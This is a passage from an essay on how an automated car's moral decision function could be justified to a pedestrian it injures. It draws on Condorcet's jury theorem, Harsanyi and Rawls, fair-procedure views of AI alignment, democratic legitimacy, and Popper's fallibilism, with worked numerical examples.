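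### Whether the majority is likely to be right

The minister could say that society's judgement is good evidence of what is right. Condorcet made the best-known argument for trusting a crowd in the same 1785 book in which he described voting cycles. He considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that each judge has the same probability p of being right and that the judges err independently.

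With three judges and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, which is already better than any one of the judges. For an odd number n of judges, the formula is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

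| Number of judges | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If each of 101 judges has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, we expect about 61 to be right, give or take 5. A majority needs 51, so it would take unusually bad luck for the majority to be wrong. If p = 0.4, we expect about 40 to be right, and it would take equally unusual good luck to reach 51. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above 0.5 and less likely if p is below it, so we need to know which is true before we trust a large majority.

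For some tasks, we can check whether people are right more often than not. Schuster and Kilov describe how machine-learning researchers use the theorem to explain why systems trained by ordinary people can outperform them. People label clear photographs of faces correctly more often than not. The system learns from these labels and can then recognise the same faces in blurred photographs, where people disagree. A designer might hope that a machine could likewise learn from people's answers to clear moral cases and extend the pattern to hard ones. Delphi, a language model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, took a similar approach. It answers prompts such as "lying to a friend" with verdicts such as "it's wrong".

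Nobody has a test for whether a child's broken arm matters more than an adult's comparable to those available for factual questions. Doctors who disagree about a mole can order a biopsy, and researchers can check a system's identification of a blurred face because somebody knows whose face it is. Replacing the crowd with professionals doesn't supply such a test for moral judgments. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's and that morally irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions. They add that if we are going to assess people's moral judgments by principles we already hold, we may as well give the machine those principles.

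That last point is slightly overstated. We may be sure of some answers, for example that a car should not injure people for its passengers' amusement, without having principles that settle every case. If people get those cases right, we have some reason to trust their judgment in others. That reason is weakest for disputed cases, though, because they are usually the ones people find hard to judge.

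Independence is also doubtful. Suppose 34 of the 101 judges read one newspaper, 34 read another and 33 read a third, and all of them repeat their newspaper's view. The readers of any two newspapers then form a majority. If each newspaper is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, the same as if there were only three judges.

A shared prejudice is worse. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four out of five questions, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, which concerns a group that most people dislike. Each judge is still right 60% of the time on average. With many judges, the majority is almost always right on the first four questions and almost always wrong on the fifth, so it stays right about 80% of the time however many more we add. The errors also fall on the people who most need protection. Evolution could produce such errors across the whole species,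 and Dale and Saad count arguments from the evolutionary origins of our values among the best empirically motivated arguments for changing those values.

A societal utility function needs numbers as well as yes-or-no answers, and a similar result holds for averages. Suppose the true utility of a slight injury is 0.85. The car in the original braking example should then brake, because braking is the better choice whenever that utility is above about 0.81. If each judge's score is typically off by 0.2 in a random direction, the average of 101 scores is typically off by only 0.02, and the car will brake about 98% of the time. If everyone also underrates slight injuries by 0.1, the average will be close to 0.75, and the car will almost always mount the pavement.

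If the theorem's conditions held, the minister could answer the question about authority and part of the question about judges. But when judges differ in reliability, the most accurate rule gives more weight to the more reliable ones instead of counting votes equally. It weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right, so someone who is right 90% of the time should have more than five times the vote of someone who is right 60% of the time. Reliable judges could also decide whether rights should limit the car. But the argument assumes that researchers have recorded the judgements correctly, so it can't establish what the numbers represent. Nobody has shown that the conditions hold for disputed moral questions.

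Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, points out that even finding the true moral view might not be enough. People hold different reasonable views, and whoever found the true one would have no reliable way to convince the others. Building it into a machine would still impose it on them. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles while people continue to disagree.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

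We can try to find fair principles by asking what people would choose if they couldn't favour themselves. Harsanyi and Rawls both did this and reached different answers.

Harsanyi, in work separate from his aggregation theorem, imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. With n people, the observer's expected utility is

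(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

which is society's average utility. A rational observer therefore chooses whatever makes the average highest.

Rawls instead imagined people in an "original position", choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their wealth, talents or moral beliefs. They have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, so they can't calculate an average across those positions. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties, then accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off.

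Suppose a town of 90 drivers and 10 cyclists has to decide how fast its automated cars should drive. The figures are invented utilities.

| Policy | Each driver | Each cyclist | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster cars | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Slower cars | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |

Harsanyi's observer chooses the faster cars, while someone who wants to protect the worst-off chooses the slower ones. Rawls objected that maximizing average utility treats society as if it were a single person. One person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but a cyclist gets nothing in return when drivers save time.

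Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by a rule of avoiding the worst possible result. It would stop you from flying to a much better job in another city, because the plane might crash. Rawls meant his principles for society's basic institutions, not for everyday risks, so Harsanyi's example doesn't apply to them. But this also makes the principles harder to apply to a car, since choosing between braking and swerving looks more like an everyday risk. They are better suited to testing the rules for a whole fleet of cars.

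*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of what people choose in practice, with 2,508 participants in total. Participants who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that prioritise the worst-off, and to endorse them on reflection. Greater attention to fairness explained the pattern, but attitudes to risk and political orientation did not.

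This is awkward for Harsanyi, because his observer treats the choice as a gamble. If people had protected the cyclists out of caution, he could have included that caution in their utilities. The studies show what people tend to choose, but we still need an argument for letting that choice govern machines. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. The pedestrian never agreed to anything behind a veil, so the minister can use the thought experiment only to argue that the rule is fair.

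The veil argument also faces the boundary problem, because someone has to decide whom the observer might turn out to be before the observer can choose a policy. Suppose 30 pedestrians from the next town use the same streets, each with a utility of 2 under the faster policy and 6 under the slower one. If the observer could be one of them, the average utility becomes about 6.2 under the faster policy and 6.7 under the slower one, so the observer now prefers the slower policy.

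Gabriel asks what people behind the veil would choose for AI and arrives at fairly general principles. They would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, they might want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In a strong version of this last principle, AI would count as aligned only if it brought the greatest benefit to the worst-off people in the world. A fleet of comfortable cars in a rich city would have trouble meeting that standard, even if it reflected the city's judgements well.

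### Principles and roles that people could accept

Real people can also agree on principles without a veil of ignorance. Rawls called it an "overlapping consensus" when people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising example, since some people defend them on religious grounds, others as a contract between citizens and the state, and others as a proven way to reduce harm.

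He also thinks that rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open. For example, a designer who accepts a ban on deliberately running people over still has to decide whether a car should brake or swerve. Rights to goods and services, in his view, give designers more guidance but have less support.

Agreement on general principles can hide disagreement about what they require. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but substantial differences in how these principles were interpreted. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented.

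*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that somebody always has to interpret general principles before applying them. It cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial part of the data people produce by labelling the answers they prefer. "Protect all road users equally" also needs interpretation. Suppose a car's software can prevent either two injuries to car occupants or one injury to a cyclist, and cyclists already face a much higher risk per mile. Giving every injury equal weight favours the occupants, while bringing people's risks closer together favours the cyclist.

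*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes. It criticises two common alignment targets, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, because both leave too many cases open and neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian while doing exactly what its passenger intended, the passenger's intention gives her no reason to accept the injury. Gabriel and Keeling's approach starts from the need to justify the car's behaviour to her, which is an advantage over approaches that start from the user.

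The subtitle of their paper calls alignment "the fair treatment of claims", and treating claims fairly can conflict with maximising a total. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, uses John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose an automated shuttle has one free seat and two people need to reach a hospital. If the first person's claim is three times as strong, a function that maximises the satisfaction of claims gives her the seat every time. A lottery could instead give her a 75% chance and the other person 25%, so that the weaker claim still counts for something. This is a principled reason to limit maximisation, though the case against lotteries may be stronger for a car that has half a second to act.

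In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) would give up preferences as the target of alignment. They object to three assumptions they find in most work on alignment: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI should follow the preferences of one or more people. They argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory. They also point out that the theory does not determine which preferences are morally acceptable, so a consistent set of preferences could still be appalling.

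They propose instead that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a relevant stake negotiates and agrees on. They think developers already do something similar without acknowledging it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up their argument that when developers train an assistant on human feedback, the criteria describe a good assistant rather than any individual's desires.

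The same is true of a human bus driver. Most passengers might prefer to skip a stop in a poor district because it would save them three minutes. If the driver skips it, he does his job badly, even though the passengers' total satisfaction has risen. His role requires him to serve every stop on the route, and passengers from the poor district can appeal to that requirement.

Role standards are therefore a better answer to the question about limits than a sum of scores. They also leave fewer quantities to measure. But the bus driver's duties can conflict, for example when waiting for an elderly passenger would make the bus late. The driver can use his judgement, but an automated bus needs a rule or a number, so it may need a utility function within the limits of the role.

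Unanimous agreement may also be out of reach. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that, in formal models with many people whose objectives conflict, no single objective can satisfy everyone. Some negotiators will therefore have to settle for a standard they did not want. And a machine can't convene a negotiation whenever a new case comes up. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, discuss resource-rational contractualism, which looks for efficient ways to approximate what people would agree to. They suggest centring it on impartial deliberation.

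If the pedestrian had a fair part in agreeing the principles, the minister can answer her question about authority. The minister can also answer the question about limits if the parties agreed on any. The choice of judges is harder to defend by appeal to agreement, because somebody had to decide who the relevant parties were before the process began. Agreement also can't correct a measurement error, such as a survey that misstates how people compare a broken leg with a broken arm.

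### What a fair vote licenses

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) observes that societies act together despite deep moral disagreement by using courts, votes, mediation and public consultations. People accept the results as good enough because they respect the procedures. The minister could therefore tell the pedestrian, "You may think the rule is wrong, but you had the same say as everyone else and you can campaign to change it."

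Gabriel gives several reasons why a vote might have this effect. Many people think voting produces better group decisions. Majority rule lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, and giving everyone one vote treats them as equals. A vote can also make principles binding in a way that a good argument for them can't, because people have actually endorsed them.

The last reason is the most useful here because it doesn't depend on the majority being right. A legitimate vote permits the government to enforce a rule and gives the losers a reason to comply with it even while they oppose it.

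Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing lets the public provide input but does not by itself make a system's large-scale decisions legitimate. They reach the same conclusion about training on human feedback and about constitutional AI, in which a system learns from a written list of principles. The 87 survey participants whose answers produced the vehicle function of 2025 were neither asked nor authorized to legislate for other road users. A parliament could supply that authority by examining the function and enacting it.

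Parliament would not have to vote on every coefficient. Gabriel discusses Mahendra Prasad's proposal to divide an AI system's rules into tiers. Society can delegate the low-level rules, but a "constitution" containing the system's fundamental goals needs stronger endorsement. Parliament could, for instance, vote on whether age may count and how much extra risk to pedestrians is tolerable, and leave a ministry to adjust the scores within those limits.

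Legislation could also give the numbers authority without requiring them to measure anything. A speed limit of 30 mph has authority because a legislature set it, and the same could be true of a score of −1.71 for a minor infraction. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a law-first approach to alignment, whereas earlier commentators mostly saw law as a way to penalise systems that break the rules. If the score's authority comes from the legislature's decision, the minister need not show that it matches anybody's private judgement. But the minister should then tell the pedestrian that the car did what the law required, rather than what society judged best.

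Legislators also need to understand what they are enacting. Most people can tell what a 30 mph speed limit allows, but few could tell from a table of coefficients that a car would kill someone rather than enter a bus lane and severely injure them. A vote for that table would be a weak reason to enforce its consequences, because hardly anyone who voted for it would have known about them.

**Minorities.** The minister's reply to the pedestrian works best when people win some votes and lose others. Suppose 101 people vote on 100 separate questions about how cars should drive, and each person is equally likely to favour either side of any question. Each person will be on the winning side about 54 times. Now suppose 60 are drivers, 41 are cyclists, and each group always votes together. The drivers win all 100 votes. The cyclists have had an equal say every time, but telling them they can campaign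 for a different result is little comfort to them.

Adding up scores can help the cyclists if they care more strongly than the drivers, but enough drivers can still outweigh them. Democracies usually address this by protecting some rights from an ordinary majority. Gabriel argued in 2022 that when AI systems take on roles to which egalitarian norms of justice apply, they must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. A fair procedure would then approve only functions that meet these conditions. The pedestrian would get limits on maximisation, but they would come from the argument for rights rather than from the vote.

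A vote among a country's citizens gives people elsewhere no comparable reason to accept the result. Tourists at least choose to enter the country, but people abroad who suffer from the fleet's emissions have made no such choice. Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, and he wants some principles to have global support. In the meantime, a national legislature could choose not to export harms that it would not allow at home, but outsiders would have no vote on whether that policy continued.

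Some people may think that even an accurate and lawful decision lacks something if no person makes it. Susienka argues that when someone is sentenced to life in prison or denied cover for a life-saving treatment, a human being should bear the moral weight of the decision. No human can do this in the half-second before a crash. A minister who signs the function and answers to the injured afterwards comes closer to bearing that weight than a manufacturer who says the public supplied the numbers.

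### Correcting what nobody can prove

Aliman and Kester would object to the demand for a full justification. They draw on an argument by Popper and his student W. W. Bartley that every proof relies on a premise, which itself can be questioned. The proofs must continue forever, go round in a circle or stop at an unproved premise. Aliman and Kester conclude that a starting point "need not and cannot logically be proven right".

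They therefore advise choosing a reasonable, well-tried starting point and then correcting it. They add that even people who claim to know objective moral truth can't predict that they will never change their minds. So a machine's values have to be open to revision whichever view of moral truth is correct.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof, but the pedestrian wanted only a reason to accept one function over another, and "reasonable" and "well-tried" already express a preference. Slavery was well tried in that many societies practised it for centuries. A follower of Popper would say that a view is well tried only if it has survived serious criticism, and that slaveholders prevented the people they harmed from criticising them. That seems right, but it means that a proper test has to include criticism from those who are harmed, which is a normative premise about how societies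 should conduct criticism.

Correction also seems to need a standard, as choosing a validation measure did, because reviewers can't call a result an error until they have decided what counts as one.

Fallibilists answer that a standard can be used without being proved, as long as it is less doubtful, for now, than the thing it is used to criticise. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors must repair at sea. They can replace any plank while they stand on the others, but they can never take the whole ship apart and start again.

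The bus-lane result is an example. Almost everyone is more confident that a death is much worse than a severe injury than they are in any survey coefficient. Researchers can use that judgement to reject the coefficients without first choosing a theory of well-being. They could also go back to the participants, explain what their answers imply and ask whether they meant it. Fallibilism is particularly useful for the question about the numbers because people can say when a function has misrepresented them. If someone later doubts the standard the researchers used, they can use other judgements to criticise it.

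The answer is weaker where people's firmest convictions conflict. Some are sure that a car should protect children first, while others are equally sure that it should ignore age. Each side can use its conviction to find an error in the other's function. If two towns tried the two policies and counted the casualties, both sides might accept the figures without changing their minds. Aliman and Kester also require a function to be free of formal inconsistencies, but both policies can meet that requirement.

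Popper also thought philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule, and should ask instead how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage and people can remove them without violence. Applied to cars, this means the minister can say that the car recorded its reasoning, that the pedestrian can challenge the function, and that the government can withdraw it before it hurts many more people. The minister need not claim that society's judges were the right ones. This is a modest claim, but the minister could support it with evidence.

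The possibility of error is also a reason for limits. Suppose a car has ten manoeuvres that are all really worth 0.70, and the function's score for each is typically off by 0.1, too high or too low at random. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.85 on average. With a hundred such manoeuvres, it will be about 0.95. A car that picks the highest score therefore tends to pick an option whose score is too high. When the manoeuvres differ in value, this can make it choose a bad one with an inflated score over a good one with an accurate score. A rule such as "never drive on a pavement above walking pace" prevents some of the worst mistakes, which is a reason to accept it even for people who don't believe in rights.

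Popper's politics may also help with the final goal. He thought governments should reduce recognisable suffering before they try to create happiness, partly because people agree more easily on what is intolerable than on what is ideal. If he was right, preventing serious injuries is a safer first goal for a fleet than maximising well-being. But someone who thinks large benefits can outweigh suffering would reject this priority, and easier agreement doesn't show that they are wrong.

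Popper conceded that the decision to listen to argument and experience is a moral one, since arguments can't persuade someone who has decided to ignore them. Bartley thought no such commitment was necessary, because critics can hold the critical attitude itself open to criticism. Even on Bartley's view, a society has to decide whose objections its reviewers will hear. The pedestrian with the broken leg can speak at the next review of the function, but a pedestrian killed by the car or a child not yet born can't. Somebody has to object on their behalf, and the reviewers need a reason to listen.
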